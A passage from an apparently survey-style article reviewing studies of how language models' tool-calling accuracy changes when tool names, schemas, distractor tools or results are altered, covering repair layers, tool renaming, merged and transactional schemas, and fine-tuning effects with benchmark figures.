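One request for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" was reworded to use "Miami,FL", and models given the new wording wrote `Miami, FL` as the location. The answer key accepts `Miami`, `Miami, Florida` and even `FL` alone, but not `Miami, FL`. Similar mismatches in argument values made up between 70% and 90% of the errors on reworded requests, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of the failures to the grading. They suggest comparing values by meaning rather than by exact match, but did not test this.

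Adding tools doesn't change the request's wording, so models should be less likely to write a value in a form the answer key doesn't list. This may still happen, though. Wrong arguments account for 23% to 71% of the errors with added tools, and the paper does not separate real mistakes from harmless variants. *Switchcraft* documents a fault that makes it impossible for some calls with nested arguments to pass. The checker always reads the outer list in the answer key as a list of alternatives, even when the list itself is the correct value.

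### Related and unrelated tools

Adding tools may lower a model's accuracy because the new tools resemble the right one or only because the list is longer. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor left that comparison for later work, but Huang, Shi and colleagues had already made a similar one with older models in *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024). They used two sets of 200 tasks with about five tools per task, and added tools either from the same category as the right ones or from other categories. Across GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek's chat model, same-category tools lowered the success rate by an average of 6.5 percentage points and unrelated tools by 5.3, so resemblance made little difference, at least for these models. Shuffling the original tools cut DeepSeek's success on one task set from 41% to 27%, a bigger loss than either kind of addition caused. A test that adds tools and also moves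 the right one may therefore be measuring both effects.

Five or six tools is also a short list by current standards. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites an experiment called RAG-MCP in which performance clearly fell as the number of tools grew from 1 to 11,100.

### Stale descriptions, renamed arguments and distractors

Chattopadhyay and colleagues combined extra tools with edits to the text of existing ones, changes they call interface drift. They tested three kinds. Description drift adds marketing language or outdated examples that mention old argument names. Schema drift renames or reorders the arguments. Candidate-set drift adds distractor tools whose descriptions overlap with the right tool's. Before scoring, their software rewrites the correct call with the new argument names.

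To find out which kind does the most damage, they applied each one separately to 300 dialogues from DICE-BENCH and tested Qwen3.5-9B on them. In this benchmark, several people talk and the details of a request are scattered across their messages.

| Drift | Original | After drift | Net loss, in calls out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.760 | 0.747 | 4 |
| Schema only | 0.767 | 0.760 | 2 |
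| One distractor only | 0.757 | 0.710 | 14 |
| All three | 0.763 | 0.713 | 15 |

The distractor accounts for nearly all of the loss. The losses from description and schema drift are too small to distinguish from noise, because the original score varied by three calls between runs with identical prompts. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the growth of their tool catalogues more closely than small edits to names and descriptions.

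That advice may not hold everywhere. Each of these dialogues originally had only one candidate tool, so the distractor gave the model a choice it didn't have before. Going from one tool to two may be harder than going from five to six. The edits also used the mild setting. On BFCL, the researchers used a stronger setting with three distractors and more kinds of edit, and the damage was much greater, but they did not repeat the breakdown there. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.580 after drift on 200 BFCL items drawn equally from four single-turn categories. Of its 84 wrong calls, 45 were for requests it had handled correctly with the original tools.

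All 45 failures were invalid or incomplete calls, often with no tool name, and none satisfied the new schemas. A complete, well-formed call to the wrong tool would have satisfied them, so most of these failures don't look like a model choosing a distractor, although the researchers describe the problem as confusion between tools. The extra tools seem to have disrupted the writing of the call at least as much as the choice of tool.

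### Whether real changes look like this

Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed these edits themselves. To check whether the edits resemble changes that software companies make, they examined 11 items dated between 2022 and 2026 from the official changelogs of Notion, a note-taking and database application, and Stripe, a payments company. Six directly matched the description and schema edits. Three more were close to candidate-set drift, because the company had added or consolidated neighbouring operations. The other two were larger restructurings, which the researchers did not try to imitate.

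In one cited item, *Renames the parameter for custom settlement timing on the Balance Settings API* (2025), Stripe replaces `delay_days` with `delay_days_override` to make clear that the value overrides a default waiting period, and classes this as a breaking change. Notion's *Changes by version* lists larger changes. In its March 2026 version, Notion replaced the `after` argument with a `position` object, and replaced `archived` with `in_trash` in both requests and results. An earlier version split the database operations into two groups. The study's edits cover the renaming of `archived` in requests, but not the `position` object, the renaming in results or the split.

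Eleven items can show that such changes happen, but not how often. The version histories in *MCPEvol-Bench*, described above, are better evidence on frequency.

### A program that checks and repairs calls

The remedy that illustrated recovery earlier is the same researchers' repair layer, SchemaShield-Lite, which needs no retraining of the model. Suppose the harbour office renames the `port` argument of `get_tide_times` to `station`, and the model still writes `port`. The repair layer works as follows:

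1. It validates the call against the current schema of the tool that the model named. It looks for a known tool name, all the required arguments and the right structure, and produces a list of errors. Here, the list would report that `station` is missing. A valid call goes through untouched.
2. If the call contains no tool name, the software has nothing to validate against. It shows the model the candidate set again and asks for a concrete call.
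3. Once it has a tool, it makes one repair request. The model receives the conversation, a compact version of the tool's schema, the failed call and the errors, and has to write a new call to that same tool.

This repair procedure doesn't use the answer key, so a developer could use it in a real system. On the 200 BFCL items, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 0.580 to 0.805. It corrected 33 of the 45 failures caused by drift and broke no calls that were still correct. It also fixed 12 requests that the model had failed before any drift. The paper does not report how the repair layer performs on the original interface, so these results don't show how much it would help when nothing has changed.

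The repair request normally keeps to the tool the model named, so it is unlikely to fix a call to the wrong tool. The 33 successes therefore probably began as calls that named the right tool or no tool. This also explains why the retry in step 2 matters. An earlier version of the repair layer that skipped calls without a tool name reached only 0.725.

To check whether a second attempt would help on its own, the researchers tested two simpler remedies in a separate run, where the score after drift was 0.590. Asking the model again with the same prompt gave 0.610. Telling it that the call was invalid and listing the available tools gave 0.625, compared with 0.795 for the full repair layer. Most of the improvement seems to come from the specific error messages together with the instruction to stay with one tool. In another experiment, leaving the compact schema out of the repair request did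 not lower the score (0.820 without it and 0.795 with it), though the software already had the identity of the correct tool.

The repair layer helped some models much more than others. The larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 0.635 to 0.845, but Llama-4-Scout rose only from 0.635 to 0.665. Llama-4-Scout often left out the tool name even when asked again, and the layer fixed only 1 of its 11 drift failures. GPT-4o-mini had little to repair because it had lost so little on the same test.

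Repairs also take time and tokens. On BFCL, the repair layer ran on 32% of requests and increased token use after drift by 47%. In a timed rerun, an ordinary call took about nine seconds and a repair added another 13, for an average of roughly 3.5 extra seconds per request.

Strict grading also affects these results. The researchers read 13 failures that the repair layer had not fixed in three other models and judged 11 to be correct calls with harmless differences, such as `the office` for `Office`. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B scored higher after drift (0.777) than before (0.740), but in 15 of its 23 apparent improvements, the grader had rejected an acceptable original answer.

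### Changing the tools, the request or the result

The changes described so far affect what a model reads before it makes a call. Zheng and colleagues' *ToolRobustBench* compares such changes with changes to what comes back after the call. It uses small programs written for the test that always return the same result for the same arguments. One task asks for the metro route from a hotel to an exhibition centre, "not just the time". The correct tool is `calculate_route`, but a similar tool, `estimate_travel_time`, takes the same three arguments.

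The researchers sampled 16 of their 40 tools, wrote 48 tasks, and altered each one in 14 ways at three levels of severity. They group the alterations into four families:

- Interface changes give tools opaque names, make descriptions vaguer, or make sibling tools look more alike.
- Intent changes make the user's request indirect, vague, cluttered or contradictory.
- Output changes rename or rearrange the fields of a result, remove some of them, insert wrong values, or add competing answers.
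- Runtime changes simulate timeouts, conflicting attempts and unhelpful error messages.

Seven models took the test. Averaged across them, the share of tasks completed was as follows:

| Family | Unaltered | Light | Medium | Heavy | Average of the three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.919 | 0.841 | 0.918 |
| Intent | 0.988 | 0.958 | 0.866 | 0.494 | 0.773 |
| Runtime | 0.979 | 0.954 | 0.603 | 0.506 | 0.688 |
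| Output | 0.955 | 0.620 | 0.528 | 0.216 | 0.455 |

Light interface changes, such as a new but readable name, did not lower the models' scores. Heavy changes lowered them by about 15 points on average, but the drop varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini both completed every task with the original tools, but only 93% and 73% after heavy changes. Average scores were almost the same for renamed tools (0.930) and vaguer descriptions (0.927). The overall interface score implies about 0.90 for lookalike siblings, so they were the hardest of the three, but by a much smaller margin than the distractor in the DICE-BENCH experiment.

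The output family lowered scores the most for every model. Part of the drop reflects a real weakness, since models succeeded 46% of the time when the researchers only renamed, reordered or nested the fields of a result, without removing any information. But the test is also stricter than an ordinary conversation, because the model has to recover the original result, not just give the user a sensible reply.

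Another part of the loss comes from tasks that may be impossible. Removing fields from the result gave the lowest score, 0.142. A human annotator judged whether the answer could still be recovered from the altered result in 60 of these cases. It was at least partly recoverable in every light case, but in only 35% of the heavy ones. The seven models between them solved one of the 48 heavy cases. Zheng and colleagues argue that the failures reveal a gap between humans and models. That is convincing for the light cases, but in many of the heavy ones the altered result probably no longer contained the information the model needed. In those cases, it is better for a model to report missing data than to guess.

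### Tracing a failure to its source

For each failed task, the scorer records the visible error, then works backwards through the stages of the call, from handling the result to selecting the tool, to find the earliest mistake. By this method, 89% of failures after interface changes came from selecting the wrong tool, and in 35% of them the visible error was something else, such as a wrong argument.

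Two small trials with GPT-5.4-mini tested whether these labels are useful. On 30 tasks with interface changes, adding a readable alias next to each altered tool name raised the number of successes from 21 to 30. On 30 tasks with altered requests, where the scorer had also traced most failures to selection, adding instructions to reason carefully about the arguments left the number of successes at 21.

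The alias trial suggests that keeping the old name in the description is an easy precaution for developers who have to rename a tool. It also indicates that the errors came from the model's trouble recognising a tool by an opaque name, since it could still do the tasks and follow the schemas.

Success also falls further when changes are combined. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of changes, such as lookalike tools combined with competing answers in the result. At medium severity, average success was 0.448, compared with 0.621 for the harder change in each pair alone.

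### Renaming tools to suit the model

More familiar tool names might raise accuracy, since unfamiliar ones can lower it. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, using models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Models of this size often call plausible tools that aren't in the schema. The researchers' method, PA-Tool, gives each tool and argument the name that the model itself would most consistently generate, and a lookup table links the new names to the real ones.

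To find that name, they show the model only the description and have it propose 32 names. Each candidate s_i then gets a score, which they call peakedness, equal to the number of other candidates that are nearly the same:

φ(s_i) = number of j ≠ i with d(s_i, s_j) ≤ α·ℓ

Here d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other, ℓ is the length of the longest candidate, and α is 0.2. Suppose a model proposed `get_tide_times`, `get_tide_time`, `get_tides` and `tide_schedule` for the tide tool. The longest name has 14 characters, so names within 2.8 edits count as similar. `get_tide_times` and `get_tide_time` differ by one edit and score 1 each, while the others score 0. The tie goes to the name closer to the one the model produces when it always takes its most probable next token.

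Renaming helped in most of the tests. On RoTBench, a set of 105 tool-use cases, it raised Llama3.1-8B's rate of selecting the right tool from 58.1% to 68.6%. On another benchmark, MetaTool, Llama3.2-3B improved from 43.6% to 60.6% at recognising that no tool fits. Llama3.1-8B also made 80% fewer calls to invented tools. The new names were often clearer to people too. For example, `Figlet`, a tool that draws text in decorative lettering, became `ascii_converter`. Software developers preferred the new names about five times as often as the originals. However, Qwen2.5-3B got slightly worse at selecting several tools at once, and on a benchmark of complete customer-service conversations, Llama3.1-8B improved only from 9.7% to 11.1%.

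A more direct fix for invented names is to restrict the model's output to valid tool names. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's RoTBench score from 49.5% to 78.1%, compared with 55.2% from renaming. Results on MetaTool were mixed, perhaps because the model may still choose the wrong valid name.

These results suggest that renaming a tool can change a model's accuracy even when the tool's function stays the same. The effect depends partly on whether the new name is closer than the old one to what the model would predict. Replacing clear names with codes will lower accuracy, while replacing `Figlet` with `ascii_converter` may raise it.

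### Whether fine-tuning is to blame

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on MetaTool examples and tested it on RoTBench, which has different tools. This is the only experiment in this group that measures a model before and after fine-tuning. The figures are percentages of cases in which the model selected the right tool.

| Llama3.1-8B | Original names | Names chosen by PA-Tool |
|---|---|---|
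| Before fine-tuning | 58.1 | 68.6 |
| After about 2,500 examples | 61.0 | 65.7 |
| After about 5,000 examples | 59.1 | 61.9 |

The researchers suggest that the additional examples made the model worse at handling unseen tools, because its score with the original names fell from 61.0% to 59.1%. That is a difference of two cases out of 105. The pattern is clearer in the other column, where renaming raised the score by 10.5 points before fine-tuning, 4.7 after fine-tuning on the smaller set of examples and 2.8 after the larger set. Fine-tuning may have weakened the model's response to familiar names, but the largest gap in that column is only seven cases.

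The other studies don't compare each model with an earlier version of itself. Granite3.1-8B, which IBM had trained to call functions, lost the most accuracy when Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor added related tools, but it was also much smaller than the other open models tested, which may explain the loss just as well. It is similarly unclear whether fine-tuning caused Qwen3.5-9B's invalid calls or GPT-5.4-mini's trouble with opaque names. A developer can use these results to judge how fragile a particular model is, but not whether less fine-tuning or different training data would have made it sturdier. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) examines that question by renaming the tools of fine-tuned agents and rejecting any call that uses an old name.

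## Tests that rewrite the interface while the task stays the same

Developers sometimes make larger changes than renaming or adding tools, such as combining a dozen tools into one or requiring confirmation before an action takes effect. Liu and colleagues tested changes of this size by rewriting one set of tools in 31 ways without changing what a model could do with them. They gave eleven models the same requests through the original and rewritten versions, and they call the resulting differences in success "schema bias".

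### How a rewritten schema keeps the same actions

The paper illustrates the idea with a tool called `modify_order`. Suppose it takes an order number and a quantity, and a user asks a shop's assistant to change order 4471 to three units. With the original tools, which the researchers call the native schema, the model writes one call:

```json
{"name": "modify_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4471", "quantity": 3}}
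```

If the shop merges all its tools into one, the old tool name becomes the value of an argument:

```json
{"name": "execute", "arguments": {"operation": "modify_order", "modify_order::order_id": "4471", "modify_order::quantity": 3}}
```

If the shop turns every action into a transaction, the model has to open it, write each argument separately and commit:

```json
{"name": "begin_modify_order", "arguments": {}}
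{"name": "set_modify_order_order_id", "arguments": {"txn_id": "t1", "order_id": "4471"}}
{"name": "set_modify_order_quantity", "arguments": {"txn_id": "t1", "quantity": 3}}
{"name": "commit_modify_order", "arguments": {"txn_id": "t1"}}
```

The first of these calls returns the handle `t1`, which the model has to copy into the other three. Nothing happens to the order until the last call.

A program called an adapter translates each version back into the same native action, which here is `modify_order` with order 4471 and quantity 3, and runs it. If τ is the series of calls that a model makes under schema variant S_i, and D_i is the adapter's translation, the model succeeds when

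D_i(τ) = a*

where a* is the list of correct native actions for the task. Many different series of calls can satisfy this. For example, the model may write the quantity before the order number, or make an invalid call, read the error and try again.

Before testing any models, Liu and colleagues checked that every variant could be used to complete the tasks. They translated the correct native actions for a task into the variant's calls, ran those calls through the adapter, and required the result to match the original native actions and final state. About 50,000 such checks exposed three bugs in the conversion code.

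This design avoids most of the grading problems described in the previous section. The grader checks only the native actions that the adapter executed, so a call can't fail just because it uses a new name. Differences in wording should also matter less, because 261 of the 397 arguments take their values from a fixed list and only 43 are free text.

Because the requests, actions and grader are held fixed, a large difference in success has to come from the interface. Some variants are harder to use than others, though. An average request needs 2.8 native actions with 2.4 arguments each, so the transaction form turns about three calls into twelve or thirteen, and the model can make a mistake in any of them. Some variants also give the model less information or show it more tools.

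### Nine operators in three groups

The researchers made the 31 rewritten schemas with nine operators, most of which they applied in more than one way. The table shows what each operator would do to the order tool.

| Group | Operator | The order tool afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tool boundaries | Merge | One operation among many inside a larger tool |
| | Split | Two tools, one for small quantities and one for large |
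| One tool's text | Nest arguments | Both arguments move inside an object called `options` |
| | Rename | `orders_modify_order`, or a code such as `fn_3b90d2` |
| | Strip descriptions | The same names and types with no explanation |
| | Reorder arguments | `quantity` comes before `order_id` |
| Several calls | Transaction | Open, write each argument, commit |
| | Reference resolution | A second tool turns the order number into a handle, which the model passes instead |
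| | Schema discovery | The model must ask for a list of operations and their arguments before it can call one |

Companies have reasons to make all of these changes. A transaction lets a bank validate a payment before it goes through, and schema discovery keeps a long catalogue out of the prompt.

### The requests and the models

Liu and colleagues created twelve synthetic domains, such as home heating, car navigation, calendars and a robot vacuum, with 13 to 18 operations each and 168 in total. A program first sampled the correct calls, then turned them into plain requests. Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote these to sound like a person talking, adding background details and remarks that no tool could act on. The 2,748 requests have a median length of 80 words; 585 need one call, 1,747 need several independent calls, and 416 need a chain of dependent steps.

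The test ran nine open-weight models on all 32 schemas, including the native one. Seven belong to earlier generations (Qwen3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4) and two to the newer Qwen3.5. It ran two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on thirteen representative schemas. Luna is OpenAI's cheap tier, so the results don't cover the company's strongest model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced an earlier generation of Luna as "a fast and affordable model".

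After an invalid call, the model received an error message and could try again. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97%, depending on the model and the schema.

### Merging costs more than splitting

A merged tool can take its arguments in three layouts. The flat layout, shown above, has a separate field for every argument of every operation. The nested layout has an `operation` field and one `arguments` object that holds the arguments of all the operations. In the union layout, each operation has its own object, and the model chooses an operation by filling in only that object. The table gives each model's success rate with the native schema and the change, in percentage points, when all of a domain's tools are merged into one.

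| Model | Native (%) | Flat | Nested | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77 | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77 | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | −17 | −19 | −36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77 | −22 | −41 | −39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76 | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79 | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84 | −1 | −64 | −2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83 | −4 | −61 | −6 |

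Liu and colleagues report a median loss of 19 points for the flat layout, although the figures in their table give 17. Results differ greatly between models. Gemma-4-12B never succeeds with the flat layout but performs almost as well as before with the union layout, while the two Qwen3 models do worst with the union layout.

The nested layout is the only one that hurts every model badly, including the newest. It is also the shortest, at about 830 tokens compared with 1,300 for flat and 1,815 for union, so prompt length can't be the reason. A likelier cause is that the layout omits information. In the paper's example, the pooled object lists every argument once without showing which operation it belongs to. The model can take the same actions as with the native schema, but it has less information about how to request them. Developers could easily adopt this layout by accident, because MCP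 call messages have a similar shape.

Success also depends on which operations share a tool. When the researchers showed models all 168 operations in the catalogue as twelve merged tools, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 66% of requests if each tool covered one domain and on 23% if the operations were grouped at random. Giving the domain-based tools neutral names such as `group_01` did not change its score. Seven of the eight models tested did better with domain groups than with random ones, by 6 to 46 percentage points.

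A partly merged tool catalogue can produce worse results than a fully merged one. Llama-3.1-8B scored 75% with the native tools and 71% with a single merged tool, but 42% with a merged tool alongside some of the original ones. In a more controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues kept the groups and tool names the same and mixed the three argument layouts within one catalogue. Scores with the mixed catalogue were below the average for the three uniform ones in 16 of 18 cases. A company that migrates its tools a few at a time may therefore get its worst results partway through the migration.

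Splitting tools lowered scores much less. Even with the finest split, which had 10.6 times as many tools as the native schema, most models scored about the same as before. Llama-3.1-8B did worse on tools split by numeric range, for a reason explained below.

Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) report in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* that merging a few tools can help. They tested nine small models on local hardware, with four interfaces to the same simulated smart homes, warehouses and other equipment. On average, the models completed 42% of tasks with eight to ten tools, 49% with four, 42% with two and 36% with one. In 28% of the runs with a single tool, the model never called it.

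Unlike Liu and colleagues' merged schemas, the four-tool interface reduces the number of actions a task requires. Each tool does more, so one smart-home task takes three calls instead of the eight needed with the finer interface. The improvement may come from this reduction rather than from having fewer tools to choose from. In Liu and colleagues' test, sorting each domain into a few groups of related operations lowered every earlier-generation model's score with the flat layout.

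### Rewriting one tool's text costs little

Nesting a single tool's arguments, removing its descriptions or reordering its arguments changed success by at most 4 points for all nine open models. Replacing the tool names with meaningless codes lowered Qwen2.5-7B's success by 27 points, but no other model's by more than 3. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the loss was 3 points at 14 billion parameters and zero at 32 billion. Chattopadhyay and colleagues likewise found almost no loss from renaming arguments in Qwen3.5-9B.

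Liu and colleagues say the losses were small because a model can identify a tool from either its name or its description. Qwen3-4B lost no points without descriptions and 2 points without meaningful names. The researchers did not remove both at once, which should cause a much larger loss if this explanation is right.

Qwen3-4B scored 7 points lower when operation names had the domain as a prefix, as in `orders_modify_order`, but nearly all of the loss came from a longer list of operations. This variant also gave the model all 168 operations instead of one domain's 13 to 18. With the full list under its original names, the model scored 71%, compared with 70% with the prefixes.

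The same problem affects the result for the closed models. Each varied by 32 points between its best and worst schema, and they were weakest with the prefixed names and the twelve merged domain tools. Both variants show the whole catalogue, and the extra operations mean they are not perfectly equivalent to the native schema. Part of the 32-point gap therefore reflects the effect of irrelevant tools, which the distractor tests also measure.

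### Spreading one action over several calls

Transactions and schema discovery caused the largest losses for most of the earlier models. Qwen3-4B fell from 77% to 28% with transactions and to 7% with schema discovery. Six of the seven earlier models scored between 3% and 29% with schema discovery. Exceptions included Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 77% with transactions, slightly above its native score.

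The extra calls alone don't explain these failures. Reference resolution also adds a call and a handle to copy, yet the models that could use it did at least as well as with the native tools. The two Qwen3.5 models handled all three protocols, but they ran with their reasoning mode on, so working through each step before calling a tool may have contributed as much to their success as better training.

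### Rewriting the Berkeley benchmark and three others

To see whether these losses occur outside synthetic domains, Liu and colleagues rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks: the 200 base multi-turn conversations from BFCL, τ²-bench (simulated airline and retail customer service), AutomationBench (office tasks with Zapier's tools) and MCP-Atlas (tasks on MCP servers). A program between the model and the benchmark gave the model the rewritten schemas and translated its calls back to the original format.

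The table gives Qwen3.5-27B's score out of 100 on each benchmark and the change in points under eight of the eleven variants tested. The benchmarks use different scoring methods, so their native scores aren't comparable.

| Variant | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench retail | BFCL | AutomationBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native score | 78 | 47 | 73 | 53 | 54 |
| All tools merged | −16 | −30 | −67 | −44 | −26 |
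| One tool per class | −2 | −10 | −41 | −29 | −40 |
| Split by numeric range | −2 | n/a | −4 | −23 | 0 |
| Nested arguments | +4 | +3 | −4 | −1 | −9 |
| Prefixed names | +8 | −3 | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| No descriptions | +2 | +5 | −23 | −11 | −7 |
| Transaction | −10 | −10 | −3 | −4 | +1 |
| Schema discovery | −8 | −1 | +2 | −5 | −9 |

Merging again lowers the score more than any other change, and the drop is much larger than in the synthetic test, where this model lost 1 point. Much of the difference may come from how the program handles mistakes. It dropped invalid calls without an error message, so the model had no chance to correct them. BFCL scores each conversation as all-or-nothing, so a single dropped call can fail the whole conversation. Scores would probably fall less in a deployed system that returns clear errors.

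Removing tool descriptions was harmless in the synthetic domains but lowered scores by 23 points on BFCL. The synthetic tools have self-explanatory names like `set_thermostat`, and Liu and colleagues suggest that BFCL's tools depend more on their descriptions.

Qwen3-4B started much lower on BFCL, at 33%, and scored 3% or less with merged tools or schema discovery. Its score fell to 10% with prefixed names, which suggests that the smaller model relies heavily on the usual names of BFCL's functions. The researchers also found that when the conversation history showed calls under the native names, the model copied those names on its next turn, so they rewrote the history to match the new schema. This step matters for any assistant whose tools change mid-conversation.

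The airline results are the weakest evidence here. They cover only 50 tasks, the standard error is 6 to 7 points, and the model under test also simulates the customer and judges part of the outcome.

Not every interface change affects success this much. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave three models six sets of tools for fixing software bugs, with 10 attempts at each of 65 problems. Overall success was similar across the sets, and the main differences were in token use and consistency. Having the model write Python code instead of tool calls used 56% fewer tokens. Adding simple search and editing tools raised the rate at which Qwen3Coder-30B succeeded on nine attempts in a row from 2.0% to 9.4%. Five of the six sets included the ordinary command line, so models could use it instead of a new tool, an option that Liu and colleagues' models didn't have.

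### Seven ways to fail

A program sorted each failed attempt in Liu and colleagues' synthetic test into one of seven modes, taking the first that applied:

| Failure mode | What happened |
|---|---|
| Livelock | The model kept retrying or asking questions until it ran out of turns |
| Transaction handle | It wrote to a transaction it had never opened, or forgot to commit |
| Rejected and stuck | It made an invalid call and never completed the required actions |
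| Wrong class | It used a merged tool or a name prefix from the wrong domain |
| Under-execution | It skipped required actions without any call being rejected |
| Over-execution | It carried out extra or repeated actions |
| Wrong arguments | It carried out the right actions with at least one wrong value |

The last three are the most dangerous in practice because they produce no error. Schema discovery mostly led to wrong arguments, so a developer watching only for rejected calls would miss the problem. With fully merged tools, models mostly got stuck after their calls were rejected, while transaction failures mostly involved handles. Gemma-4-12B went into livelock on any merged tool, and Qwen2.5-7B tended to do too much under almost every schema.

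These labels are better for comparing schemas than for diagnosing a single failure. Liu and colleagues had three language models relabel 150 failures without seeing the program's label. At least two models agreed on 88% of them. The program's label matched the majority in 77% of those failures where it had chosen one of the five modes that the models could detect from the record.

### The right action in the wrong form

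Some rejected calls make the model's intent clear. With the merged shop tool, a model might write the original `modify_order` call with the correct order number and quantity. The action is right, but no tool has that name any more. Liu and colleagues call this a schema-form failure. To count such failures, they reran the test and executed every invalid call that the adapter could translate.

For fully merged tools, this raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success by 69 points and Qwen3-4B's by 38, recovering nearly all they had lost from merging. On numeric-range splits, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's success by 23 points, recovering almost all of that model's loss. These models understood the requests and could find the right operation, but they kept writing calls in a form the schema no longer accepted. A one-sentence instruction was enough to recover much of Qwen3-4B's loss from full merging.

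The small models that Lee and colleagues studied made a related error by calling familiar tools that weren't in the schema. Here the old name is still in the prompt, as one of the permitted values of `operation`, so the model can produce it without having learned it in training. It may be treating the list of operations as a list of tools.

Gemma-4-12B and the Qwen3.5 models had almost no schema-form failures, so Gemma's complete failure on flat merged tools has a different cause. In a few cases, running invalid calls instead of rejecting them also lowered scores. For example, Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points higher on the merged domain tools when the software rejected invalid calls and let the model retry, perhaps because it corrected the values as well as the form.

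### Predicting which schemas will be hard

Testing every candidate schema in full takes a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues looked for a way to rank them with less. They judged each method by the rank correlation between its ranking and the one from the full tests, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Evidence for each schema | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to correct calls on 36 simple instructions | 0.52 |
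| How often the model follows the schema on 36 simple instructions | 0.57 |
| Success on 36 of the real requests | 0.72 |
| Success on 100 of the real requests | 0.81 |
| Success on 800 of the real requests | 0.92 |

Each simple instruction asked for one operation and came from the schema alone. Results on these instructions can overstate or understate how well a model handles full requests. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction protocol on 97% of the simple instructions but succeeded on only 28% of full requests, while Qwen2.5-32B followed it on at most 3% but succeeded on 77% of full requests. Following a protocol for one action is evidently a different skill from following it through a longer task.

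About a hundred requests per schema is a reasonable minimum for a developer choosing between designs. At a success rate near 75%, a hundred requests give a standard error of about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a 40-point loss but not a 3-point one. On the four existing benchmarks, 36 tasks gave a correlation of 0.82, close to the 0.84 between two halves of the same benchmark.

### General models and specialists

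Most of these measurements come from synthetic, single-message requests in which every argument is required, while real users leave details out and change their minds. Only two models were tested on the rewritten versions of existing benchmarks, so other models' losses may be larger or smaller.

The eleven models are also general-purpose, and none had been fine-tuned on the native schema. The researchers wrote that schema for the test, so it was presumably as new to the models as the rewritten versions. A drop in performance from the native schema to a rewritten one shows that the new form is hard to use or conflicts with a model's general habits. It is weak evidence of how much a fine-tuned model depends on the tools it was trained with. The small losses from renaming, in particular, may not carry over to such models, since *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* found large losses after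 narrow fine-tuning.

Paschalides and colleagues tested two function-calling specialists, which came last among their nine models. FunctionGemma completed 19% of tasks and xLAM-2 completed 25%. More than half of xLAM-2's runs ended in an error. The researchers take this as a sign that such models don't generalise to tools they discover at run time. But FunctionGemma has only 268 million parameters, and xLAM-2 ran in a heavily compressed 3-bit version, which can by itself cause malformed calls. The benchmark also has no scores for either model before its specialist training.

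## Training one model and testing it as its tools change

Tests on finished models leave open whether fine-tuning made those models fragile. Lv and colleagues looked into this by training one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a fixed set of tools and then testing it on altered versions of its tasks. They tested the untrained model as well as checkpoints (saved copies) from an SFT run and a GRPO run. Each score on an altered task therefore has both of the baselines described earlier. The researchers call this setting OpenAgent, and they presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 under the title *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*

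### Twelve tools for finding places in Beijing

The tools run in a sandbox, a local program that simulates a database of places in Beijing. `caller_id_lookup` turns a phone number into a place's name, `search_map_coordinates` turns a name into coordinates, and `find_contact_at_coords` turns coordinates into a phone number. No tool does any of these conversions in reverse, so to locate the place with the phone number 00001433, a model has to look up its name, `sqtdfxvz`, and pass that to `search_map_coordinates`. The other nine tools return a place's district or category, the distance between two points, or a discounted ticket price. The names and phone numbers are random strings, and the test places don't appear in the training data, so a model can't answer from memory.

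There are 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks, each needing between one and six calls. SFT adjusted all of the model's weights over 800 steps, using records of successful solutions. GRPO ran for 280 steps with eight attempts per task and this reward:

reward = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format

When a call failed during RL, the sandbox returned only a basic error code, with no advice on what to do next.

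The untrained model answers 29.3% of unaltered test tasks correctly. SFT reaches 65.6% after 200 steps and 82.3% after 800. RL reaches 54.0% after 40 steps and 91.4% after 280.

### Four kinds of shift

At step t, the model chooses its next action from the history so far,

h_t = (q, a₁, o₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

where q is the user's query, each a is an action such as a tool call, and each o is an observation, meaning whatever the tool returned. A mistake at one step stays in the history and can affect every later step.

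A query shift changes the wording or content of q. An action shift changes the tools, including their names, descriptions and rules, or the format of a call. An observation shift changes what a call returns. A domain shift changes all three but keeps the way the tools depend on one another. The table gives an example of each test and the percentage of correct answers from the untrained model and the final checkpoints.

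| Shift | Test, with an example | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unaltered tasks | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Query | Reworded: "what's the meter gap between" two places | 20.9 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Query | Padded: one question inside a paragraph of pleasantries | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Action | Renamed argument key: `args` becomes `arguments` in every call | 31.8 | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Action | Small edit to a name: `search_for_map_coordinates` | 29.3 | 76.7 | 90.6 |
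| Action | Synonymous name: `lookup_location_latlong` | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
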